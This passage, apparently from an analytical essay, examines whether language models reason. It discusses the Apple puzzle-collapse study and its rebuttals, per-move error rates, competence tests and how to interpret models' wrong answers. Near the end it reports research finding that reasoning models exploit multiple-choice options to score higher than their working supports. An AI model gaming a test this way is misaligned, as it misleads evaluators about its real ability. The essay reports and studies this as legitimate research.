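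"The Illusion of Thinking" concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning, and that writing longer traces could help only up to a point. The paper acknowledged that four puzzles are a narrow sample of reasoning, but many commentators took it as proof that the models did not reason at all.

### The replies and their faults

The most widely read reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. Lawsen credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply makes three main objections, some stronger than others.

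The strongest objection concerns the River Crossing puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat with three seats for every puzzle with more than three pairs, which made the puzzles with six or more pairs unsolvable, and they marked the models wrong for not solving them. In a revised version, they dropped those puzzles and pointed out that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

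Lawsen's objection about length was weaker. The first version of the reply assumed that models had to rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which would use up their 64,000 tokens at around seven disks, close to where accuracy collapsed. But the models wrote the final list only once. At about ten tokens per move, eight disks need roughly 2,550 tokens and ten need roughly 10,230, so the limit shouldn't matter until about 13 disks. Lawsen corrected this, along with a separate mistake about tokens per move, and admitted that the collapse came well before the limit. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi and never ran out, so length was not the main obstacle there either.

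Lawsen then argued that the models had chosen to stop early, and quoted one that broke off to avoid making its answer too long. That surely happened sometimes, but an answer that stops early should be correct up to that point, and Shojaee and colleagues found mistakes long before the end. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255.

Lawsen's remaining objection was that a long list of moves is the wrong thing to ask for. He asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, and reports very high accuracy, though he says he ran too few trials for a firm statistical result. A bigger problem is that programs for the Tower of Hanoi appear in many programming textbooks, so a model could produce one by retrieval. Even a model that didn't would only have shown that it could state the procedure, and Shojaee and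 colleagues had already found that including the procedure in the prompt didn't help. The two results are consistent if these models had the procedure but couldn't carry it out reliably for hundreds of moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objections about length and impossible puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, starting each request from the position the model had just reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks, and often moved disks back and forth legally without getting closer to a solution. The study used one model and ten trials per puzzle size, so the thresholds are approximate, but the length of a single reply is unlikely to explain these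 failures.

On River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. This is easier than it sounds, because the model can repeat a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair rows back, for a total of 197 crossings. As long as each actor stays with their agent, nobody breaks the rule. The model had most trouble with five pairs and three seats, where very few sequences work. Still, the 197 correct crossings show that length alone doesn't make the model fail. The Tower of Hanoi is different because every second move depends on where the disks are at that point, so the model has to keep track of them.

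### How much a small error rate explains

Another possible explanation for the Tower of Hanoi results is that the models could work out the correct moves but occasionally made a mistake. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it produces a perfect list of n moves with probability pⁿ. Ten disks require at least 1,023 moves, so a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would solve the puzzle only about 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²³).

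| Disks | Moves | Perfect lists at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

A score can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per move would solve most five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles but very few eight-disk ones. Failure with ten disks alone therefore doesn't show that the model lacked the procedure. People would also make mistakes if they had to write out the 1,023 moves for ten disks without a set in front of them.

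But a constant rate of occasional slips doesn't explain everything Shojaee and colleagues found. If every move were equally likely to go wrong, the first error should come at about the same point however many disks there were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The first 31 moves of an eight-disk solution also solve a five-disk puzzle, apart from which peg the disks end up on. A model that almost always solves five disks should get through those moves easily and do just as well when it next has to move the same five disks. If half of all attempts failed by move 40 at a constant error rate, accuracy per move would be about 98.3%, and only 58% of five-disk attempts would succeed. Some of this may be noise, but it suggests that extra disks made individual moves less accurate, as well as adding more chances for error.

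Nor do the errors come simply from the random choice of tokens. Shojaee and colleagues ran the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 again with the software always taking the most probable token. It then collapsed at eight disks, whereas with random choice it had solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. (This doesn't affect the table, since a network can rank the wrong move highest without any randomness.)

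Lawsen also points out, fairly, that this kind of calculation assumes a model can't notice and correct its mistakes. But because a reasoning model can check its moves in the trace before it gives a final answer, an error in that answer is also a failure to check. The calculation also doesn't help anyone who needs a correct list of moves. Tal Linzen of New York University, whose lab found results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

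All the models in the Apple study date from early 2025 or before. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem, but he gave no puzzle scores and said it would be interesting to revisit the results. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks the Apple team found the limit of how many steps the models' training let them follow, and that newer models have raised this limit, though unevenly. If he is right, we can infer little about current models from the eight-disk threshold, but it would still be worth knowing whether they have a different one.

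### When "it has the competence" is an empty claim

Cohen's argument about human irrationality seemed to rule out any evidence against people's competence, and defenders of language models can argue the same way. If a model fails, they can blame the prompt. If it fails with a better prompt, they can blame the length limit, then the random choice of tokens, and so on. No failure would then count against the model's competence, and we could learn nothing about what the model can do from the claim that it is competent.

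A dispute about analogies shows why even a reasonable excuse for a model's failure needs a test. Millière and Rathkopf describe puzzles of the form "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Webb and colleagues found that language models did at least as well as the average person on these. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models got worse, which they took to show that the models had no general ability to make analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting along the new alphabet, which models do badly without running code. If they are right, a model that can run code should do well on the shuffled puzzles, and if it still fails, counting was not the problem.

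An auxiliary factor is therefore a good excuse only if it makes a difference when someone removes it. Millière and Rathkopf also require that it be independent of the ability in question. Nobody can excuse a model from a multiplication test on the ground that multiplying is an extra demand. Someone who claims that a wrong answer was a slip should say in advance which ability the model has and what got in the way. Several cheap tests could then prove them wrong:

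- Ask again, many times. A system that slipped should usually get the question right. One success in several tries isn't enough, because someone guessing at a yes-or-no question has a 97% chance of being right at least once in five.
- Rephrase the question without changing the answer. If the model succeeds only with one wording, it probably has something narrower than the ability claimed.
- Shorten the problem. If the model fails with three disks as well as with ten, the number of moves is not to blame. The short version should be unfamiliar, so that the model can't simply recall the answer.
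- Allow more steps. If the model ran out of room, its accuracy should rise with a longer trace. It counts against this excuse if the model had more room and left it unused.
- Point out the error without giving the answer. A system that slipped should usually be able to fix a line once someone has identified it. The tester should also object to some correct lines, because a model that gives in to every objection will appear to correct itself.

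On the last of these tests, Claude's result on the geometry problem from Berenson's daughter was mixed, because it corrected its answer only after a large hint. Results on the Apple puzzles were also mixed. The models did much better on shorter puzzles, so they weren't just producing moves at random, and they also did better when asked for a program instead of a list of moves. But they didn't use all the space they had, and their accuracy still collapsed on longer puzzles with shorter replies or a written procedure. This is strong evidence against the claim that the models could carry out the procedure at any length and merely ran out of space, but only weak evidence against the claim that they could reason about small towers.

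Each time researchers remove a likely obstacle and the model still fails, it becomes less plausible that the model has the ability, though someone can always suggest another obstacle that might explain the failure. Researchers can sometimes also look for the method inside the network. Some errors may be so basic that nobody with the ability would make them under any conditions.

### One rule and a thousand names

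*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) combines rephrasing and changes of length in a single test of one very simple ability, putting things in order. Each prompt contains sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and "Bob is in front of Carl", in shuffled order, followed by a question about whether the person at one end of the line is in front of the person at the other. A line of n people takes n − 1 sentences, and the rule for "in front of" is the same for four people as for 1,024.

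Each problem comes in two versions with the same answer. The second version turns some sentences around, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffles everything again. Jiang and Zhai measure the share of problems where the model gets both versions right (R), both wrong (D), or exactly one right (U). The shares add up to 1, and the average accuracy is R + U/2.

Two models with the same accuracy can differ in how often their answers depend on a problem's wording. A model with R = 75% and D = 25% has an average accuracy of 75% and never changes its answer between versions. A model with R = 50% and U = 50% has the same average accuracy, but its answer depends on the wording for half of the problems. A model that guesses at random would have an R of about 25%.

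With four people, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got both versions right 97.0% of the time. With 1,024 people, its accuracy on the original wording was 77.5%, but it got both versions right only 56.8% of the time and both wrong 10.5% of the time. On the other 32.7% of problems, it got exactly one version right, so a change that made no logical difference determined whether its answer was right. Another model, GPT-5-mini, had almost equal accuracy on the two versions across all sizes, 70.0% and 72.0%, because 278 answers went from right to wrong while 314 went from wrong to right.

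The choice of words also mattered. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version, averaged over all sizes, fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" to 78% of these questions, though "yes" was correct for only half. Jiang and Zhai also further trained the small open model Qwen3.5-9B on ordering problems that used other words. It scored 100% on problems with those words but stayed close to chance on "in front of", so it had evidently not learned a rule that it could apply to any ordering.

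GPT-4.1 had to answer with a bare yes or no, which may have left it too little computation. Jiang and Zhai therefore tested GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model with a setting for reasoning effort that affects how long its traces are. These are its accuracies on each version:

| Reasoning effort | Original, 4 to 1,024 people | Reworded, 4 to 1,024 people | Original, 2,048 people | Reworded, 2,048 people |
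|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

With up to 1,024 people, most of GPT-5.4's errors disappeared once it could write a trace. The model could therefore put things in order, even though its scores without a trace were poor. This is strong evidence that limited computation caused most of those errors.

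With 2,048 people, more steps were no longer enough. At high effort the model wrote over 16,000 tokens on average for the reworded version but got only 65.0% right, and none of its answers was cut short. At low effort its traces for that version were shorter than those for the smaller problems, much as the Apple team had found near the collapse. Jiang and Zhai also changed how they presented the problems at this size, so they can't say the extra length alone caused the drop.

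A length limit can still distort the results of a test like this. With its trace switched on and a limit of 24,000 tokens, the larger Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 100.0% of the original versions that it finished. Counting unfinished answers as wrong lowers that to 87.0%. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone who has to work within the limit, but it would be a misleading measure of whether the model can order a list.

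Jiang and Zhai count a model as competent only if it answers correctly on every size and every equivalent wording. One confirmed failure shows that it doesn't meet this standard, and no finite number of successes can prove that it does. But a person who fully understands "in front of" would probably make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 shuffled sentences, and so would also fail. That person would still have the competence in Millière and Rathkopf's sense, which concerns ideal conditions.

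The test also can't show why a model failed. The question is always about the two ends of the line, so a model can get the answer right without linking any sentences together. If Amy is at one end and a sentence puts her in front of Bob, she must be in front of everybody. A model that gets the answer wrong may have tried to link the sentences and failed, missed the one sentence it needed, or read "behind" the wrong way round.

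## What the kind and pattern of errors show

A wrong answer is rarely enough to establish why a model failed, but it can make some explanations more likely than others. How much depends on how hard the question was and which wrong answer the model gave.

### How much one wrong answer counts

In the pen problem, a shop buys 17 boxes of 24 pens and sells 139 pens, which leaves 269. Suppose a model replies with only a number. Assume for now that it either worked the problem through internally or guessed, and that the two were equally likely before we saw the reply. If E is what we then observe, the probability that the model worked the problem through is

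P(worked | E) = P(E | worked) / (P(E | worked) + P(E | guessed)).

P(E | worked) is the probability of observing E if the model worked the problem through, and P(E | guessed) is the probability of observing it if the model guessed. This table uses invented figures:

| What we observe | Probability if it worked the problem through | Probability if it guessed | Resulting chance that it worked it through |
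|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer to an easy problem | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| A wrong answer to a hard problem | 80% | 99% | 45% |
| The answer "259" to the pen problem | 3% | 0.5% | 86% |

On the easy problem, a wrong answer is 9.5 times as probable if the model guessed as if it worked through the problem. This number, called the likelihood ratio, is only about 1.2 on the hard problem, because the model will probably get the answer wrong either way. A wrong answer on the hard problem therefore barely changes the even odds we started with.

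The answer 259, which is what Answer D gave, is evidence that the model did work the problem through. A model that multiplies but takes 17 × 4 to be 58 instead of 68 arrives at exactly 259, whereas a guess could be any of hundreds of numbers. The pen problem could itself be the easy problem in the table. In that case, someone who hears only that the model got it wrong should think that it probably guessed, and someone who hears that it said 259 should think that it probably didn't. They disagree because the second person knows more. (All the other wrong answers together then have a probability of 7% from working and 94.5% from guessing, so any of them would typically leave only about a 7% chance that the model worked the problem through.)

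The result also depends on how well informed a guess is, because a better-informed guess is harder to tell from a calculation with a slip in it. Without doing the whole multiplication, a model might narrow the answer to the ten numbers in the two hundreds that end in 9. It would then guess 259 about 10% of the time, and the chance that it worked the problem through would be 23% instead of 86%.

Several errors can be much stronger evidence than one. If a model misses two easy problems and the misses are independent, the likelihood ratio is 9.5 × 9.5, or about 90, and the chance that it works through such problems falls to 1.1%. But if a single cause, such as misreading the word "boxes", produced both errors, the second adds almost no evidence.

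### Errors that look too basic to be slips

Some critics argue that language models make mistakes that no reasoner would make. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) makes this argument about OpenAI's GPT-4, which he considered the best model of its time. He gave it 21 simple reasoning problems, most of which he had made up and the rest of which he had altered, so that the model would be less likely to recognise them. GPT-4 solved none. Arkoudas was even more concerned about its explanations, which he found fundamentally flawed, because he thinks reasoning means deriving the right answer for the right reasons.

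Arkoudas expected readers to reply that humans also make mistakes. He doesn't accept that people in general reason well, though he thinks most could learn to with training. He does accept that trained reasoners slip when they are careless or tired, but says they promptly correct themselves. GPT-4's errors were different, in his view, because they concerned concepts as basic as logical entailment and set membership. If a person kept making such mistakes under repeated questioning, Arkoudas would conclude that the person lacked the competence to reason. He would still think so if the same person had produced many examples of perfect reasoning, which he would suspect came from memorisation or cheating.

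Arkoudas's argument is much better than pointing to one wrong answer. An error that survives repeated questioning is unlikely to come from an unlucky choice of token, and 21 varied problems are less likely to share a single misleading feature. But one critic's selection of 21 problems can't show how often GPT-4 failed at simple reasoning. At least one of them was not simple for people either, since it was an altered version of Wason's card task, which most people get wrong. Arkoudas can reply that his standard is the trained reasoner, but then GPT-4's failure shows only that it lacked a trained reasoner's competence, not that it was "utterly incapable of reasoning", as he concluded. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so its errors are weak evidence about models released years later.

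Reasoning models have attracted the same charge. Samuel's *Is AI really thinking and reasoning — or just pretending to?*, published by Vox in February 2025, quotes Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, who called what OpenAI's o1 does "a kind of meta-mimicry". She said that older models imitated people's statements, while o1 imitates the process by which people arrive at them. Its training data includes many examples of that process, such as doctors working towards a diagnosis. OpenAI had not radically changed the design of its models, and o1 still got easy questions wrong, as older models had. Vallor saw those failures as "compelling evidence that it's not reasoning at all".

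Samuel's article also describes a failure by an earlier version of ChatGPT. When a user asked how a man with a boat could get himself and a goat across a river, the model gave a ridiculous answer that mentioned a cabbage, which was not in the question. In a centuries-old puzzle, a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river without leaving the wrong pair alone together. The model had probably recognised this puzzle and reproduced its solution.

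Here again, the particular error is more informative than the fact that the answer was wrong. The cabbage is strong evidence that the model didn't reason its way to that answer, so Vallor is right about failures of this kind. But if the model mistook the question for a famous puzzle, it should do better when there is no such puzzle to confuse it with, or when someone warns it. Samuel reports that models often do fine once the user says it is a trick question. So the failure is much better evidence that the model did not reason this time than that it does not reason at all.

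A model may also do something between reasoning and retrieving. Ajeya Cotra, who was studying risks from AI at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared models to physics students. One student copies the answers from the back of the book, and another understands the subject so deeply that he can derive any equation on the spot. Most have memorised 25 equations and try to work out which one applies. Cotra told Samuel that a model is like a student who isn't very bright but is extremely diligent and has memorised 500. That student will do well until a question needs an equation outside the 500, but failing that question wouldn't show that the student did no reasoning on the others.

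### Too many errors, absurd errors and errors on easy questions

In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the view that ChatGPT has a mind much like a person's. They use the term "performance–existence fallacy" for treating poor performance as evidence that a system lacks linguistic or cognitive capacities. They point out that children give irrelevant answers, make things up and wander off mid-conversation, yet nobody doubts that children think. They also imagine aliens with perfect memories who conclude that humans have no minds because we can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago.

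As they define it, this isn't always a fallacy. Poor performance can be good evidence that a system lacks an ability, as a wrong answer to the easy problem was. Cappelen and Dever accept something close to this later in the book. They say that a runner who never finishes a mile in under ten minutes is not Olympic-calibre, and that there is plausibly a level of performance below which we can't take a claim to a cognitive ability seriously. But they insist that people, including eight-year-olds, must be above that level. They then answer three arguments that models fall short of it.

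One argument that language models do not reason is that they make too many errors. Researchers led by Karthik Valmeekam gave models hundreds of puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks, and an early OpenAI model produced a workable plan for 1% of them, compared with 78% for people. In another study, GPT-4 answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33% of questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer?", although she is his mother. Cappelen and Dever reply that such gaps may not last, and that the next version of ChatGPT was already much better with blocks. They also doubt that anyone has a single success rate at planning, because success depends on the task. An eight-year-old will succeed at almost every task like planning how to eat a candy bar, but nobody could finish reading some plans in a lifetime. If reasoning required a model to match people on every task, people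 would fail a similar test, because models beat them on some tasks. A critic therefore has to say which tasks matter and why.

This is a fair demand, but critics can often meet it. Moving a few blocks is about as plain a case of planning as there is, and a model that succeeds at it 1% of the time can't reliably plan such moves. The comparison with eight-year-olds also supports claims about having a mind better than claims about having particular abilities. An eight-year-old who can't do long division certainly has thoughts, but lacks that ability. So even if Cappelen and Dever are right that many errors are compatible with having a mind, those errors may still show that a model can't reason about a particular kind of problem.

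Another argument is that models' errors are catastrophic. Someone who says the capital of Missouri is St. Louis instead of Jefferson City has made an ordinary mistake, but someone who answers "grilled cheese sandwiches" has apparently not understood the question. Cappelen and Dever adapted an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. It replied that Dave Yeates had walked across at low tide in 1975, in about five hours and two minutes. When they asked immediately afterwards whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, it said no and explained why.

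Cappelen and Dever reply that people also give absurd answers when they are under stress, have dementia or weren't listening. An absurd answer is less worrying once we know where it came from. For example, "Only on Tuesdays" is a sensible reply from someone who thought you had asked about their yoga class. They suggest several such explanations for models. Perhaps the Channel question presupposes that someone has walked across, and the model invented a record because it tends so strongly to give people what they ask for. Perhaps the model that failed with blocks could plan but couldn't keep track of where the blocks were. And perhaps ChatGPT was like an inattentive student who reads too quickly when it solved a river puzzle in the traditional way even though the boat had room for everything.

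Cappelen and Dever tested only the last of these explanations. When they told ChatGPT to read the puzzle carefully and not to assume it was a familiar one, it put everything in the boat. Poor memory would be a good explanation for the failures with blocks if the model did much better when the prompt listed every block's position after each move. The tendency to invent records should disappear if the prompt explicitly allows the model to reject the question.

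The last argument concerns errors on easy questions. If someone adds 3,477 and 2,508 and gets 5,975 instead of 5,985, we hardly doubt that they can add, because forgetting to carry the 1 would produce that error. If they say that 1 + 1 is 3, we might well doubt it. Cappelen and Dever reply that people do occasionally get very simple things wrong for no apparent reason. They also question whether what is easy for us is easy for a model. In the hollow mask illusion, people look at the inside of a mask and see a face that bulges outwards. We don't conclude that they can't see, because human vision developed in a world where almost all faces bulge outwards. A model is shaped by training instead of evolution, so its normal conditions may differ from ours.

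Bhatia's sliding-tile program, for example, failed on a board that was one move from the solution. Such a board is very easy for a person, but it was unusual for the program, which had probably never seen one like it. We can say this only because we know what Bhatia trained the program on. Anyone who defends another model this way should be able to identify the unusual questions before seeing which ones the model gets wrong.

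### Where the comparison with people holds

People who reason still fall for trick questions, contradict themselves and defend conclusions that don't follow, so none of these errors can prove on its own that a model didn't reason. But an error can reasonably change our minds more about a model than about a person, because we have a lifetime of evidence that other adults can do simple sums. Suppose we are 99% sure that a colleague works such problems through rather than guessing. With the same invented figures as before, a wrong answer to the easy problem still leaves us 91% sure. If we start out only 50% sure about a model, the same error leaves us 9.5% sure. The error is equally strong evidence in both cases, but we already know much more about the colleague. People who say "humans make mistakes too" often assume that a model deserves the same initial confidence as a person, which critics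 dispute.

The comparison can also mislead critics. In people, abilities tend to go together, so an adult who thinks that 1 + 1 is 3 probably can't do any arithmetic. Models' abilities are much less even, which researchers call "jagged intelligence". Quanta Magazine notes that reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a very hard contest for school pupils, around the time the Apple team reported that such models collapsed on puzzles. When Arkoudas says he would conclude that a human who made GPT-4's mistakes couldn't reason, he is relying on a link between abilities that may not exist in a model. For the same reason, a model's Olympiad medal is weaker evidence that it can handle everyday problems than a person's medal would be.

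The usual excuses for people's errors don't carry over to models either. Arkoudas mentions carelessness and tiredness, but a model can't get tired the way a person does. Different factors interfere with a model's performance, such as too little computation, so the fact that people slip shows only that slips are possible.

### Errors that follow a rule

In another example from Cappelen and Dever, a gang hires a safecracker who fails to open the safe. If the gang learns that he can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones, it can plan around that. If his failures have no pattern, the gang knows only that he sometimes fails. Similarly, we can learn more about a system's abilities from which questions it gets wrong, and how, than from how many it gets wrong.

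John Seely Brown and Richard Burton studied patterns of this kind in children's arithmetic. In a 1978 paper, they treated many errors as "bugs", like faults in a computer program. A pupil with a bug consistently follows a procedure that is partly wrong. For example, a pupil who answers 145 to 253 − 118, instead of 135, may be taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever number it belongs to (8 − 3 = 5, 5 − 1 = 4 and 2 − 1 = 1). If so, we can predict the pupil's other answers. The pupil will get 258 − 113 right, because the larger digit is on top in every column, but will answer 355 instead of 245 to 402 − 157.

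On a test where half the problems require borrowing, this pupil would score about 50%, and so might a very careless pupil who understood subtraction. Telling them both to concentrate would not help the first pupil, who is already concentrating but using the wrong procedure.

On a definition like Broome's, the pupil with the bug reasoned by following a bad rule. The pupil wasn't guessing, and the error wasn't a slip, because doing the sum again would give the same answer. Systematic errors can therefore be better evidence of reasoning than scattered ones, though they are also better evidence that the system lacks the correct method. But to show that a system follows a bad rule, we have to predict its wrong answers to new questions, not just find a rule that fits the old ones.

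Language models make systematic errors too. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 190. A model that subtracts them gets 185. Researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse when questions included irrelevant details like this. An answer of 185 would suggest that the model followed a rule such as "use every number in the question", not that it can't add. That rule gets most school problems right because they rarely contain irrelevant numbers.

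Errors can also show a mixture of processes. In 2024 Prabhakar and colleagues studied how GPT-4 and two other models decoded shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of one turns "cat" into "dbu". Anyone who knows the rule can decode any text, whether or not it makes sense. When the models wrote out their steps, accuracy depended on how many places each letter had to move, as we would expect if they were counting and sometimes made mistakes. But it also depended on how common the shift was in their training data and how probable the decoded text was. Changing only the probability of the answer moved GPT-4's accuracy between 26% and 70%. Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that the models combined memorisation with a probabilistic kind of genuine reasoning. These models are now old, but the method still works. Researchers can vary something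 that should make no difference to anyone following the rule and see whether the errors change.

### Making the same mistakes as people

If models reasoned as people do, we might expect them to make the same mistakes. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*, using the erotetic theory of reasoning. According to this theory from philosophy and psychology, people treat information as raising a question with several possible answers, then use new information to pick one, often discarding the others too soon.

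Suppose you hear that a woman is either quiet and clever, or tall and athletic. You then learn that she is quiet. Many people conclude that she is clever, but this doesn't follow, because she could be quiet, tall, athletic and not clever. According to the theory, people treat the first sentence as a question about which description fits her. "Quiet" matches the first description, so they drop the second. In a harder example about playing cards, 60% of people accepted a conclusion that didn't follow.

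Richardson and colleagues used a program based on the theory to generate 383 problems for which the theory predicts a particular fallacy. They put the problems into unfamiliar settings, such as an alchemist's laboratory in which "cosmic dust is transmuting", so that models couldn't simply recall the answers. They asked 38 models what, if anything, followed. For each model, they calculated the share of its logically incorrect answers that the theory predicted. This share tended to be higher for models with higher scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences between answers. The rank correlation was 0.360, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation at least this strong would arise by chance less than 3% of the time.

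The title overstates this result. The linear correlation is 0.364, so differences in the models' Arena scores account for only about 13% of the variation in the share of errors that were human-like. Only that share changed with the score. The stronger models were no better or worse at getting these problems right, and a model's score was not significantly related to how many of the predicted fallacies it produced overall. Richardson and colleagues also compared the models with the theory's predictions, not with people who had answered the same 383 problems.

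The other experiment reversed the order of the premises, which makes no logical difference but often affects how people reason. For most of the models, this prevented a significant share of the fallacies. For example, half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fallacies became correct answers, as did 68% of GPT-4.5's. So the errors depended on a feature of the problem that also affects human reasoners, rather than occurring at random.

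Richardson and colleagues suggest that models may be developing something like human mental shortcuts, but they also mention that stronger models may have trained on more human reasoning, including its fallacies. At least some of the errors could have a simpler explanation. After the premises "cosmic dust is transmuting and vital mercury is time-bending, or..." and "cosmic dust is transmuting", the predicted fallacy is to conclude that vital mercury is time-bending. An induction head, which Chan and colleagues discuss, would produce the same conclusion by repeating what followed "cosmic dust is transmuting" the first time. A human-like error is therefore evidence against random guessing, but it doesn't show that the model reached its answer the way a person would.

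Studdiford and Lupyan (2025), in *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, asked people and language models about everyday situations. Some of the models' correct answers came from the wrong reasons. Some of their mistakes looked catastrophic but came from applying the wrong model of the situation, often in the way people do. This supports Cappelen and Dever's point that an absurd answer can have an intelligible source. The river puzzle with the roomy boat is an example, since the traditional solution is correct for a boat that holds only one item. The absurdity of an answer is therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning went into it, because a system that reasons carefully about the wrong situation can end up further from the truth than one that makes a vague guess.

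### One wrong answer, several possible causes

The pupil who answered 145 to 253 − 118 may not have the bug. The pupil might have borrowed correctly to get 13 − 8 = 5 in the last column, but then forgotten to reduce the 5 in the tens column to 4. The next step is then 5 − 1 = 4, and the answer is again 145. This could be a slip by someone who knows how to borrow. The teacher can tell the two explanations apart by changing the question slightly, to 254 − 118, which is 136. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will say 144, and one who borrows but forgets to reduce the 5 will say 146.

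Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, tried to find out how common such ambiguity is. They started with wrong answers to school word problems and had Claude Sonnet 4 write 12 explanations for each, in the voice of a confident seventh-grade student who makes one mistake. A second model judged whether each explanation was realistic. A third continued each explanation from just before its final answer, to check that it led to the intended wrong answer. The researchers trained a small model for this last step because more capable models kept correcting the mistake, even when told not to.

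After the team removed explanations that repeated the same misconception, 1,848 wrong answers had at least one explanation left. Of these, 52.6% had two or more, and about 30% had three. These figures show that different mistakes could lead to the same answer, but not that real students made all of them. Language models wrote the explanations, rated how realistic they were and classified them as the same or different, so the true share could be higher or lower.

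One failed explanation was for a problem in which Julia buys a package of spoons, gets 5 more from her husband, uses 3 and has 12 left. The wrong answer to be explained was 4. Claude correctly worked out that the package held 10, then subtracted 6 for no good reason. A student who subtracted both 5 and 3 from 12 would also get 4, which is a much more believable mistake. The judge gave almost a quarter of the explanations the lowest score for realism, which it reserved for those that were incoherent or forced the answer like this. It is easy to write an explanation that ends in a given wrong answer, so being able to write one is little evidence that it is true.

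Multiple-choice tests make errors even harder to interpret, because the options themselves affect how models answer. Test writers often base the wrong options on common mistakes, but a model may pick one without having made that mistake. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on 15 sets of questions, with and without options. Most of the larger models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they could see the options before writing a trace. Working out an answer and then choosing the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. Some models beat random guessing when they saw the options without the question, including Qwen3-32B, which did so by 13 points.

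The version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML adds that the wrong option a model chooses often misrepresents the mistake it made. Suppose the pen problem offered the options 98, 259, 269 and 547. A model that got 249 through some other slip wouldn't find its answer in the list and might settle for 259, and we would wrongly conclude that it had made the slip with 17 × 4. A random guess would also be 259 a quarter of the time, up from 0.5% when the model had to come up with the number itself. If a model that works the problem through still gives that answer 3% of the time, the chance that a model answering 259 worked the problem through falls from 86% to about 11%.

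## Partial credit in human exams and what it assumes

A wrong answer can have several causes, so teachers ask pupils to show their working, and examiners give marks for it. Defenders of language models often cite this practice when a model gets something wrong. Whether the comparison works depends on what examiners give those marks for and what they can assume about the people who sit exams.

### How examiners mark working

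AQA is one of the boards that set GCSEs, the exams most pupils in England take at about 16. Andrew Taylor, head of AQA's maths curriculum team, tells teachers in a training video that maths mark schemes have to reward method as well as answers. AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/1F Foundation Tier Paper 1 Non-Calculator Mark scheme* (2024) defines several kinds of mark. A method mark is for a correct method that could lead to a correct answer. An accuracy mark is for a result that follows from a correct method, though the marker doesn't always have to see the method, because the result may imply it. A follow-through mark is for correct working after a mistake in an earlier step.

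In one four-mark question, pupils have to subtract the cost of two items at £4.50 each from a total of £28.50, then divide what is left by three to find the price of a scarf, which is £6.50. They can earn one method mark each for calculating 2 × 4.5, subtracting "their 9" from 28.5, and dividing "their 19.5" by 3. "Their" means the pupil's own figure, even if it is wrong. A pupil who writes 2 × 4.5 = 8 but does everything else correctly gets £6.83 and earns three of the four marks. An answer of £7.50 earns two marks as a "special case", because a pupil can reach it by mixing up the quantities and doing the rest correctly. Here the examiners infer the mistake from the wrong answer, but they do this only for a mistake they expected.

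If a question doesn't ask for working, AQA generally gives full marks for a correct answer alone, but SQA, the Scottish exam body, normally gives no marks for a correct answer without working (*Mathematics Marking Guidance*, 2024). SQA also tells markers to keep marking after an error, but to give marks for the later work only if it is about as difficult as it would have been without the error. It warns them that a correct answer doesn't guarantee full marks, so they have to read the working even when the answer is right.

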